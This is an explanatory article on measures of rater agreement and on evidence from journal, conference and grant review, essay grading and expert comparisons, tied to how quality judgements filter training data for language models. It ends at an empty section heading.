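# Low rater agreement on quality and what it means for curating AI training data

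## What rater agreement is and where quality judgements enter training

Rater agreement is the extent to which independent raters reach the same verdict on the same item. A rater may be a journal reviewer, an editor, a teacher marking essays, a paid annotator or a language model. Researchers in medicine, psychology and the study of peer review have measured agreement for decades, mostly to find out whether a different rater would have reached the same verdict. Agreement now also matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers use quality judgements to select much of what these models learn from. If two raters would select different material, the choice of rater affects what the model learns.

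### Choosing the text

A language model's training starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus. Nobody grades these predictions by hand, so the choice of text largely determines what the model can learn. Most of the text comes from Common Crawl, an archive of scraped web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the archive at around 250 billion pages, and much of it is junk. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every step of the clean-up for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which began with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules against spam, adult sites, garbled text and languages other than English left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A quality filter, a small classifier that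 scores each document by its similarity to a reference set of good examples, then ranked the remaining documents within each of 24 topics. The rank determines how often a page appears in the training data. In one example plotted in the report, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times.

People's judgements enter this process when someone decides what counts as spam, and again when someone picks the reference set. The classifier then filters the documents, since no team could read 9.7 billion of them. Albalak and colleagues point out that "high-quality" has no settled definition for pretraining text. In common use it means text that people wrote and probably edited, such as Wikipedia, books, patents and peer-reviewed articles. These texts also reflect earlier judgements, because editors and reviewers approved them long before anyone built a filter around them.

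### Choosing between answers

A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model names George W. Bush, then continues with state governors, an executive order and facts about the calendar. A model with the later training gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

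Developers first train the model on sample questions and answers. They then collect preference data by asking raters which of two answers to the same prompt is better. In the classic method, developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score, and then train the language model further to make high-scoring answers more likely. A popular shortcut is to train the language model directly on the pairs. Raters often grade the strength of their preference, for instance on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the grade to "A is better" or "B is better" before training. Lambert cautions that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

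Here the judgements sit in the written instructions to raters and in each rater's choice. The rater is now often another language model because it costs less. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one by a strong model costs less than a cent. Sometimes nobody compares the answers. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length, Ettinger and colleagues took every preferred answer from a large model and every rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family. They applied a single judgement about the two models to every pair of answers. For the version that answers directly, they added pairs that a language model had judged.

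### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that raters who label at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the notation of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026),

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if the two raters labelled independently, each keeping to their usual proportions of labels. To get $p_e$, multiply the two raters' proportions for each label and add up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 at chance level and negative below it.

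Kappa is therefore the agreement raters achieve beyond chance, as a fraction of the most they could achieve beyond chance, and it is easy to misread. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled results from 48 studies and found a mean kappa of 0.17 among journal reviewers. They described this as agreement on 17% more manuscripts than chance would produce. But if chance alone yields 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.17 corresponds to raw agreement of 58.5%, an increase of only 8.5 percentage points.

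Suppose two raters sort 100 web pages into "keep" and "discard", with these invented results:

| | B keeps | B discards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 89 | 5 | 94 |
| **A discards** | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| **Total** | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The raters agree on 90 of the 100 pages, so $p_o = 0.90$. But each keeps 94% of the pages, so $p_e = 0.94 \times 0.94 + 0.06 \times 0.06 = 0.887$, and kappa is $(0.90 - 0.887)/(1 - 0.887)$, or about 0.11. If they had agreed on 45 pages to keep and 45 to discard, with the ten disagreements split evenly, $p_e$ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.8.

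Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it occurs in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes a yes-or-no finding on which two examiners agreed in 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of those 53 agreements were "yes". The paper also shows that kappa would rise to 0.77 if the agreements were split into 27 "yes" and 26 "no" and the disagreements stayed the same.

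Some researchers treat the low figure as an artefact. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of language models as raters, reports raw agreement beside the corrected measures because lopsided labels can lower the corrected measures even when raters nearly always agree. Reporting both is sensible, but the low kappa in the table above also reflects real disagreement. The two raters discarded 11 pages between them and agreed on only one. The 90% raw agreement hides this disagreement, which should worry anyone who hired them to find bad pages.

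Kappa in this form handles two raters who both label everything. Krippendorff's alpha covers messier cases. It compares disagreement instead of agreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

with $D_o$ the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement to expect by chance. Its endpoints match kappa's: 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance, and below 0 for systematic disagreement. As *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains, alpha accepts any number of raters, tolerates missing ratings and adapts to the type of scale. For plain categories every mismatch counts the same. For numerical scores the usual choice is the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 weighs sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5.

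For scores, researchers more often report the intraclass correlation. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, a study of grant review, treat each score as an overall mean plus a contribution from the proposal, with variance $\tau^2$, plus a remainder with variance $\sigma^2$. In this simple model the remainder takes in the reviewer's harshness and taste as well as plain error. The intraclass correlation for a single rater, and for the average of $n$ raters, is then

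$$\text{ICC}_1 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2} \qquad\qquad \text{ICC}_n = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

If the variance in ratings from all other sources is twice the variance between proposals, reliability is 1/3 for a single rater and 0.6 for the average of three raters.

An ordinary (Pearson) correlation is no substitute for the intraclass correlation. Bornmann and colleagues warn that the Pearson correlation overstates reliability whenever reviewers differ in their average score or their spread. If one rater gives three essays 1, 2 and 3, and another gives the same essays 3, 4 and 5, their Pearson correlation is 1 even though they never give an essay the same score. The single-rater intraclass correlation, estimated from these six scores, is 0.

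### Reliability and validity

All these measures assess reliability, which is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same item agree. Validity, a separate property, is how well a rating measures what its users want it to measure.

Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong if they share a bias, meaning an error they have in common. Suppose five raters are asked which of two answers more accurately says when the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War. One answer is a single sentence with the right year, 1648. The other is three well-organised paragraphs and gives 1658. None of the raters looks it up, and all five prefer the long answer. If this happens on a hundred such questions, with the long answer on the left half the time, kappa between any two raters is 1 but every label is wrong. Adding five more raters with the same habit would not correct the labels. Lambert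 lists several shared biases that are familiar in preference data, including preferences for length, for certain formatting and for answers that flatter the user.

A high intraclass correlation does not show that raters are judging quality, because $\tau^2$ includes anything about an item to which raters respond alike. If they all reward length, differences in length count as differences between items. But low reliability does limit what a single rating can measure. Under the model above, the correlation between one rater's score and the item's underlying score is the square root of $\text{ICC}_1$. When $\text{ICC}_1$ is 0.34, that correlation is 0.58, so a single rating cannot track quality, or anything else, very closely.

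Testing whether ratings are valid requires something to check them against, and Erosheva and colleagues note that grant and journal review have no accepted gold standard. Some researchers use later citations, but others object that citations miss novelty and rigour. Low agreement also does not necessarily mean that review has failed. Erosheva and colleagues mention that editors and funders may deliberately seek reviewers with different expertise, which can lower agreement and improve the decision.

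Human and machine raters may fail in different ways. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are "high-noise and low-bias", while data from language models are "low-noise and high-bias". A model used as a rater would then score well on reliability even though its errors all lean the same way. This is a generalisation from practice rather than a measurement, and "low" can only be relative, since Lambert also finds biases in human raters. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* proposes adding a language model to a pool of human annotators and computing alpha for the mixed group, to see whether the model agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. This common check is limited because a model that passes has matched the annotators, including any bias they share.

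### Why agreement figures rarely compare

Comparing a kappa from essay marking with an intraclass correlation from peer review doesn't reliably show which raters agreed more. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures for language research, advises against reading the scores as absolute, since they depend on the measure, the balance of labels, the number of raters and how fine the scale is. For example, Bornmann and colleagues pooled peer-review results and reported a mean intraclass correlation of 0.34 across 44 coefficients and a mean kappa of 0.17 across a separate set of 26. The gap could come from the formulas, the journals or both.

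The rating scale affects measured agreement even when everything else is fixed. Suppose one rater gives every good page a 5 and every bad page a 2, while another gives them 4 and 1. Their raw agreement on the five-point scale is zero, but it rises to 100% if the same scores are collapsed to pass and fail.

The base rate, meaning the share of items that belong under each label, also affects kappa. Suppose two raters each recognise 90% of good pages and 90% of bad ones, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 82% of pages whether the collection is 50% good or 95% good, but kappa is 0.64 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots kappa for raters of fixed accuracy and finds the effect evident once one label covers more than about 60% of items. Data curation routinely goes past that point. For example, a filter that keeps the top quarter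 of its pool splits the labels 25 to 75, and two raters choosing at random in those proportions would agree on 62.5% of pages.

An intraclass correlation can describe the reliability of a single rater's scores or of an average across raters, so it matters which one is reported. Erosheva and colleagues analysed 2,076 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, most with three reviewers, and found 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. A widely used rule of thumb calls anything below 0.4 poor and anything from 0.6 to 0.74 good, so the same set of reviews rates as poor on the first figure and good on the second.

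The range of items can matter even more. If the true differences between items shrink while raters stay as noisy as before, $\tau^2$ falls and so does the correlation. When Erosheva and colleagues kept only the better-scoring applications, the single-reviewer figure dropped to zero or almost zero once fewer than about 70% remained. Part of that drop comes from their method, because they ranked applications by the same scores whose agreement they then measured, which squeezes the averages together. But the formula also predicts a drop. An earlier mock review produced an estimate of exactly zero, but all 25 of its applications had already won funding. Later writers overlooked the effect of this narrow range and cited the result as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

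Preference data tend to lie at this narrow end. Developers try to collect comparisons between answers from the model in training or a closely related one, so the two answers are often similar. Lambert, for example, reproduces a pair from two test versions of ChatGPT with nearly the same content. Disagreement over such a pair is much weaker evidence that the raters are unreliable than disagreement over an encyclopaedia article and a page of spam would be.

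## How far reviewers, editors and graders agree about quality

Researchers have studied rater agreement longest in journal peer review. Bornmann and colleagues found 84 such studies, published between 1966 and 2008, and could use 48 of them, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation was 0.34, which means that only about a third of the variation in reviewers' scores comes from differences between manuscripts. The average kappa was 0.17.

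Both figures are low, and 0.34 is probably too high. It comes from a model that lets reliability differ from study to study, which gives small studies a fair amount of weight. When Bornmann and colleagues instead assumed one common reliability, which gives large studies most of the weight, the mean fell to 0.23. Larger studies found less agreement. In their regression, going from 100 manuscripts to 500 lowers the expected reliability from 0.40 to 0.34. They attribute this to publication bias, with journals publishing small studies that find high agreement but publishing findings of low agreement only when the sample is large. Agreement was also higher in studies that didn't describe their rating scale, an omission they treat as a sign of weaker work, though only four of the 44 coefficients in the regression come from such studies.

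They found no reliable difference in agreement between the social, medical and natural sciences, between full papers and conference abstracts, or between decades. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers made no detectable difference either, but only three coefficients came from journals known to hide names, so their conclusion that blinding has no effect on agreement is too strong. The similarity across fields is based on more data, and it is evidence against the idea that low agreement is peculiar to "soft" subjects. They favour the sociologist Stephen Cole's explanation that researchers in every discipline lack consensus about work at the frontier.

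### Two committees for the same papers

Journal studies mostly compare individual reviewers. A conference can test the whole process, including the discussion and the final decision, by running it twice. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has done this in two different years. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the 2014 test, which they ran as that year's programme chairs. They picked 170 of 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. Every paper had at least three reviewers per committee, plus an area chair, who acts much like a journal editor and settles the decision with the programme chairs. For the 166 papers that completed the process, the decisions were:

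| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepts** | 22 | 22 |
| **Committee 2 rejects** | 21 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers, or 74%. Committee 1 accepted 43 papers and committee 2 accepted 44, so

$$p_e = \frac{43}{166}\cdot\frac{44}{166} + \frac{123}{166}\cdot\frac{122}{166} = 0.613 \qquad\qquad \kappa = \frac{0.741 - 0.613}{1 - 0.613} = 0.33$$

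They split on the other 43 papers, or 26%, which was close to what had been predicted before the results came out. The two chairs had guessed 20% and 25%, and the median forecast on a public prediction site was around 30%. People were startled, however, that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. That fraction is imprecise because it is based on only 40-odd papers, and Cortes and Lawrence estimate that between 38% and 64% of accepted papers would be accepted again in a second review.

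They also split each review score into three parts: a component common to everyone who reviewed the paper (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general harshness (0.24), and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper (1.27). Harshness accounts for only about 9% of the variation in scores, so correcting for it, as the conference already did, cannot remove much disagreement. In the corrected scores, about half of the variation is opinion that other reviewers do not share.

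Even 50% may be too high. Cortes and Lawrence say it fits the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores, but averages of three reviews should agree better than single reviews do. If half of the variation in each corrected score is common to all reviewers, the formula for $\text{ICC}_n$ in the previous section predicts a correlation of about 0.75. A correlation of 0.55 corresponds to a single-review reliability of about 0.3, which is close to the figure for journals. The gap may arise because reviewers on the same committee discuss the paper, which can bring their scores closer to each other but not to the other committee's.

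*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version of the test, run in 2021, when annual submissions had grown more than fivefold. This time the committees did not know which papers had a duplicate. Of 882 duplicated papers, 203 (23%) received different decisions, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Kappa, computed from the paper's counts, is 0.34. The total includes 118 papers that were withdrawn after their authors saw the first reviews, which count as agreed rejections although no committee decided them. Without these, the committees disagreed on 27% of papers and kappa is 0.31. Either way, reviewing was about as consistent as it had been before the conference grew.

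Beygelzimer and colleagues then asked what would happen if the conference accepted fewer papers or more. Area chairs had marked which acceptances they would give up and which rejections they would reverse, and had recommended a small group of papers for talks or short "spotlight" presentations. This gives four possible cut-offs:

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | Improvement over chance |
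|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 8% |
| All acceptances except the expendable ones | 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 35% |
| Actual decisions plus the near misses | 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

The last column is in effect kappa as a percentage. Accepting fewer papers would have made the conference's decisions more arbitrary, but accepting more would have barely changed how arbitrary they were. At the strictest setting, one committee chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, and only three were on both lists. Part of this drop in agreement would occur with any noisy score, because two noisy rankings overlap less in their top 3% than in their top third even if the noise is the same throughout. Choosing talks may also be more subjective, since it depends partly on how many people would want to hear them. Any selection that keeps only a small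 top fraction has the same problem, though it should be milder for web pages, which vary far more in quality than conference submissions do.

After the decisions, the organisers showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had reached different decisions. In 48% of responses, the respondents considered the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they preferred the other committee's. Some splits arose because one committee had found a wrong proof or close prior work that the other had missed, which a more careful reading could fix. Others came from different views of how much a contribution mattered, where more careful reading would not obviously help. The organisers received feedback from both committees on only 18 papers, so the proportions are rough.

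In a parallel survey, Beygelzimer and colleagues report that co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about the papers' relative merits roughly a third of the time. Since co-authors know their own work well, this suggests that hurried reviewing is not the only cause of disagreement.

### Review scores and later citations

In 2021, Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 papers' review scores with the citations the papers had gathered over seven years. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between average review score and the logarithm of citations was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Reviewers' answers to a separate yes-or-no question about potential impact had a slightly higher correlation, at 0.16. The best predictor, at 0.25, was reviewers' stated confidence in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that this reflects clear writing, which makes reviewers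 more confident and may also attract citations.

They traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers and found a correlation of 0.22 between their scores and citations. They conclude that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at ranking strong ones. That is plausible, but the accepted papers had already been selected using much the same scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation just as it lowers reliability. The accepted papers also all appeared in the same prestigious venue, while the rejected ones ended up in places ranging from leading journals to a web page. Neither effect shows that reviewers ranked the strongest papers well, and the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

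Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge that citations are a poor measure of quality. They also argue that consistency shouldn't be the goal, since committees can agree and still be wrong. They would rather a committee's mistakes varied, because consistent mistakes shut out the same kind of paper every time. Consistent mistakes are also a problem when filtering training data. A rejected paper can go to another conference with other reviewers, but a biased filter applies the same mistake to every document it scores.

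### Grant proposals

The lowest agreement figure in this literature comes from grant review. Pier and colleagues (2018) had reviewers score 25 proposals as the US National Institutes of Health would, and estimated an intraclass correlation of zero. All 25 proposals had already won funding, and this narrow range of quality lowers the correlation, as the previous section explained.

Erosheva and colleagues have a second objection, about the estimate itself. The standard method estimates the variance between proposals as

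$$\hat{\tau}^2 = \frac{MS_{between} - MS_{within}}{n}$$

where $MS_{between}$ measures how far the proposals' average scores spread, $MS_{within}$ measures how far reviewers of the same proposal differ, and $n$ is the number of reviewers per proposal. When the second quantity exceeds the first, the method returns exactly zero. With only two or three reviewers per proposal this can easily happen by bad luck, even if the proposals do differ in the reviewers' eyes. The 95% interval around the zero from Pier and colleagues ran up to 0.14.

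When reviewers score the full range of proposals, their agreement is low but clearly above zero. Besides the 0.34 at the National Institutes of Health, Erosheva and colleagues found 0.37 for 72 applications reviewed through the American Institute of Biological Sciences. They list earlier single-reviewer estimates of 0.18 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund. At the Australian Research Council, which had removed roughly the weakest fifth of proposals before review, the estimates were 0.15 and 0.17.

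So the zero estimate does not show that grant review is arbitrary, but it may still describe the choice that matters most to a funder, the one among good proposals. Erosheva and colleagues respond that reviewers were scoring against every conceivable application, and might draw finer distinctions if asked to compare only the strong ones. The hypothesis is reasonable, and they call for an experiment to test it.

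*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) has the largest dataset, with 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Across the funders, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review and from 0.50 to 0.65 for the average of all an application's reviews. The next section covers this effect of averaging.

Their figures also show how the range of scores affects the intraclass correlation in practice. Reviewers disagreed least at the Foundation Dam, where a typical score lay 0.54 points from the average for its application on a seven-point scale, and most at the Kavli Trust, where it lay 1.00 points away. Yet the intraclass correlation was higher at Kavli, 0.26 against 0.18, because scores there were spread about twice as widely and the larger disagreements hid less of the difference between applications. A funder that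 looked only at the intraclass correlation would conclude that Kavli's reviewers agreed more.

Hesselberg and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, and several were wrong. They expected specialists chosen for their knowledge of the topic to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists disagreed more, by about 15% of the average disagreement. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* also reports slightly larger score gaps between pairs of more expert reviewers. Expertise alone evidently does not make raters agree, and it may give them more to disagree about. Reviewers of the same gender agreed slightly more, by about 2% of the average disagreement.

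Only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from reviewers who were habitually out of line with their colleagues, so replacing them would change little. About 24% came from the applications, some of which divided reviewers more than others, and 55% remained unexplained. It is unknown how much of the unexplained part reflects a reviewer's lasting taste for certain kinds of proposal and how much reflects their mood that day. To separate the two, researchers would need the same reviewer to score the same application twice. The distinction matters when deciding what to do with disagreement, because a model could learn a reviewer's lasting taste but not a passing mood.

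### Student essays

Essay graders were among the first raters researchers studied this way, mostly because college admission depended on their grades. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had many judges grade the same set of student papers. More than half of the variability in the grades came from random error or the preferences of individual readers. That share is of the same order of magnitude as in peer review, even though student essays involve no frontier research and many readers can judge them.

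An earlier and much smaller study was more encouraging. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) correlated the marks of 20 readers on 38 essays and looked for groups of readers who marked alike. They found one large factor common to the readers, which indicates considerable agreement. They also found three weak factors, which might be schools of thought about good writing, but warned that these groupings could be due to chance, a real possibility with 38 essays. The two studies are compatible, since readers can share a general sense of what a good essay is and still differ widely over a particular one. If the schools of thought are real, though, a reader's departures from the average are partly predictable, and treating them all as random error discards information.

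### Research proposals in pairs

In all of the studies so far, raters gave scores or verdicts. Preference data record which of two items a rater thinks is better, and one recent study collected such comparisons from experts. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. They first needed to know how well people could do it, so they had ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field rate 135 proposals written by a language model. Four researchers rated each proposal. The researchers worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

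Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers outside the discussion pair 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, the figure was 49%. Agreement was clearly above chance only when raters had discussed the proposals and felt strongly confident, in which case their preferences matched outsiders' 68% of the time. Some of that advantage may be luck, because this was the best of six combinations of confidence and stage (before or after discussion) and was based on only 65 comparisons.

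The 53% should be read with the same caution as the zero in grant review. The same model wrote all the proposals, both proposals in each pair answered the same question, and the best candidates had already survived several rounds of selection. The raters also had only 90 minutes for 15 proposals and another 60 for discussion, or about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the *TASTE* post at LessWrong, an online forum, objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion.

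To build a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one rater was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that other experts agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time on the resulting 92 pairs. The filter used only one rater's confidence and scores, so the other experts' agreement is a fair check. But the 77% applies only to clear-cut pairs, and even on these the other experts disagree nearly a quarter of the time.

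The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the experts on 60% of the pairs. The other models scored within the range expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Human raters had the same instructions and disagreed for more varied reasons, so adding more models with this bias would not be like adding more experts.

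Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used language models to sort the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. More often the researchers understood the proposal and still disagreed. In 23% they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. The first three causes are errors, which it is sensible to correct or average out. A difference over what makes research important is harder to call an error, and averaging two such views may produce one that neither researcher holds.

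### Do raters at least agree on the worst work?

People who know these results often say that reviewers agree on what is bad but disagree about the middle and the top. They usually cite how often reviewers agree on each side of a cut-off. For example, *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the top ones.

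Reviewers who reject most of what they see will agree on many rejections by chance, which can explain most of the gap between their agreement on rejections and on acceptances. In the 2014 NeurIPS test, committees deciding at random would have confirmed 26% of each other's acceptances and 74% of each other's rejections. The real committees confirmed 51% and 82%. Both figures are about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which is what a kappa of 0.33 means. In any two-way decision where both raters accept the same number of items, this fraction is the same for acceptances and rejections, so agreement on accept-or-reject decisions cannot show that raters are better at recognising bad work.

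Scores are more informative, but the results are mixed. In the study of reviewer expertise, the gap between two reviewers' scores was larger for poor applications than for good ones, the reverse of the pattern in the funding decisions. However, poor applications could score anywhere from 2.0 to 5.0, while fundable ones had to score between 1.0 and 1.9, so reviewers had more room to disagree about the poor ones.

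The better evidence comes from Erosheva and colleagues, who measured reliability within subsets taken from the top or bottom of the ranking. Reliability rose above zero only once a subset included about the top 70% of applications or the bottom 40–45%. Reviewers could thus tell bad applications from very bad ones somewhat better than good from very good, although they could not reliably rank those in the bottom two fifths either. This may be partly because reviewers were willing to give the best possible score but reluctant to give the worst, which would bunch the strong applications together. Individual scores differed most in the middle of the ranking.

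The very best work may be an exception. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a review of how funders choose projects, describes two analyses of some 130,000 grants from the National Institutes of Health. In the first, grants with better review scores led to more citations and patents. The second found that this relationship came from the top 2% of scores, and that there was almost no relationship between 2% and 20%, the range where funders usually set the cutoff. Reviewers may recognise exceptional proposals, or well-known applicants may attract both high scores and citations. The NeurIPS committees agreed on only three papers for talks and spotlights, which gives little support to the first explanation, though they were choosing partly for broad interest.

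Agreement seems to depend more on how far apart two items are in quality than on whether they are good or bad. In the safety-proposal study, agreement on confident judgements about the same question rose from 68% to 83% when the rater had scored the proposals at least two points apart, although this left only about 19 comparisons. Reviewers can usually separate a poor paper from a good one because the difference is large. Most of the difficult decisions in peer review are between papers close to the cut-off, and a second committee would reverse many of them.

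## What averaging removes and what it leaves

If a second committee would reverse many decisions, the obvious remedy is to ask more raters about each item and average their scores. How much this helps depends on why the scores differ. Leaving out the overall mean, one can write the score that rater $j$ gives item $i$ on occasion $k$ as a sum of five parts:

$$x_{ijk} = q_i + b_i + s_j + t_{ij} + e_{ijk}$$

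Here $q_i$ is the item's quality and $b_i$ is the shared bias, such as extra credit that every rater gives a page for being long. The rater's severity, $s_j$, is how harsh or generous that rater is with everything. The rater's taste, $t_{ij}$, is a lasting liking or dislike for that particular item. The error, $e_{ijk}$, changes from day to day with tiredness, haste or mood. Shared bias matters for selection only when it varies between items, because raising every score by the same amount would not change the ranking.

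Suppose $n$ raters each score an item $m$ times. If the parts are independent, the variance of the average around $q_i + b_i$ is

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_t^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nm}$$

Adding raters shrinks severity, taste and day-to-day error at the same rate, while asking the same raters again shrinks only the day-to-day error. Nothing in the formula shrinks $b_i$.

| Part of the rating | Averaging over more raters | Evidence that identifies it |
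|---|---|---|
| Quality | Keeps it | An outside measure of quality |
| Shared bias | Keeps it | An outside measure of quality |
| Severity | Shrinks it, or cancels it from the ranking if every rater scores every item | A rater's average over many items |
| Taste | Shrinks it | The same rater departs from the others in the same way on a second rating |
| Day-to-day error | Shrinks it | The same rater gives a different score on a second rating |

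Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) divide error along similar lines in *Noise*, a book on variability in professional judgement. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, an interview with Nesterak, Kahneman explains that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, where bias is the average error and noise is the variability of the errors. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book to cancer radiotherapy, then divides noise itself, with total noise squared equal to level noise squared plus pattern noise squared. Level noise is severity. Pattern noise is whatever is particular to a rater's handling of one case, so it includes both taste and day-to-day error (the book's "occasion noise"). In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) repeat the book's example of a judge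 who is harsher than average in general (level noise) but relatively lenient toward white-collar criminals (pattern noise).

Kahneman recommends that organisations run a "noise audit", in which interchangeable employees judge the same cases separately. The spread of their judgements is enough to measure noise, so nobody needs to know the right answers. Without those answers, though, an audit cannot detect a bias that the employees share. Kahneman defines noise as "unwanted variability" and adds that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical. Whether differences in taste count as noise therefore depends on what the ratings are for.

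### Telling the parts apart

Most rating data, including the Norwegian grant reviews in the previous section, contain only one score per rater per item, so a rater's taste can't be separated from day-to-day error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of tests that language models score, therefore runs every combination three times.

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, collected such repeats from people. They had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces, then rate them all again a week later. About half of the women rated by their own taste and the rest by what they thought others would like. For the women who used their own taste, the variance divided as follows, with under 2% left over for differences between sessions:

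| Share of variance | Abstract art | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between items on which raters agree | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Individual taste for particular items | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Severity | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Error | 22.6% | 18.2% |

For the paintings, taste was twice as large as error, so a second score from the same woman would raise reliability only from 0.16 to 0.18, while a score from a different woman would raise it to 0.28. The split between taste and error may be quite different for quality judgements of essays or web pages, but the same method applies.

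A simpler check is to compare how well raters agree with themselves and with each other. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of how masculine or feminine a face looked correlated 0.87 with their own earlier ratings and 0.79 with other people's, so nearly all the stable variation in ratings was shared across raters. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37. Much of the disagreement about dominance came from lasting differences between raters, which researchers would have treated as error if they hadn't collected repeat ratings.

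One objection is that raters may remember their first answer, which would make error look like taste. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* estimates that memory contributes little to repeated beauty ratings. The interval between ratings may matter more. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story, then repeat both tasks months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. This is only one reader, but it suggests that a judgement can have a stable part and an unstable part, and that a week may be too short to reveal the unstable part.

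Repeated ratings are less informative when the rater is a language model. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) compares a model's labels across three identical runs and across versions of the task that are structured or presented differently. A model can reproduce its labels almost perfectly on identical runs and still change them when the researcher rearranges the task, so agreement between runs makes the labels look less arbitrary than they are.

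Severity is easier to estimate because it shows up in a rater's average, and it can be large. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated emojis that language models had picked to match sentences. Differences in the annotators' overall levels made up 29.1% of the variance from random factors, while differences between items made up 7.3%. An analyst can subtract each rater's average, but *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* warns that a rater with a low average may think less of everything or may just use the scale differently. Subtracting the average also doesn't remove differences in taste. In the emoji study, all three annotators rated everything, so severity could not affect the ranking of the models, yet leaving out either of two annotators changed which model came first.

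### Asking raters to judge their own labels

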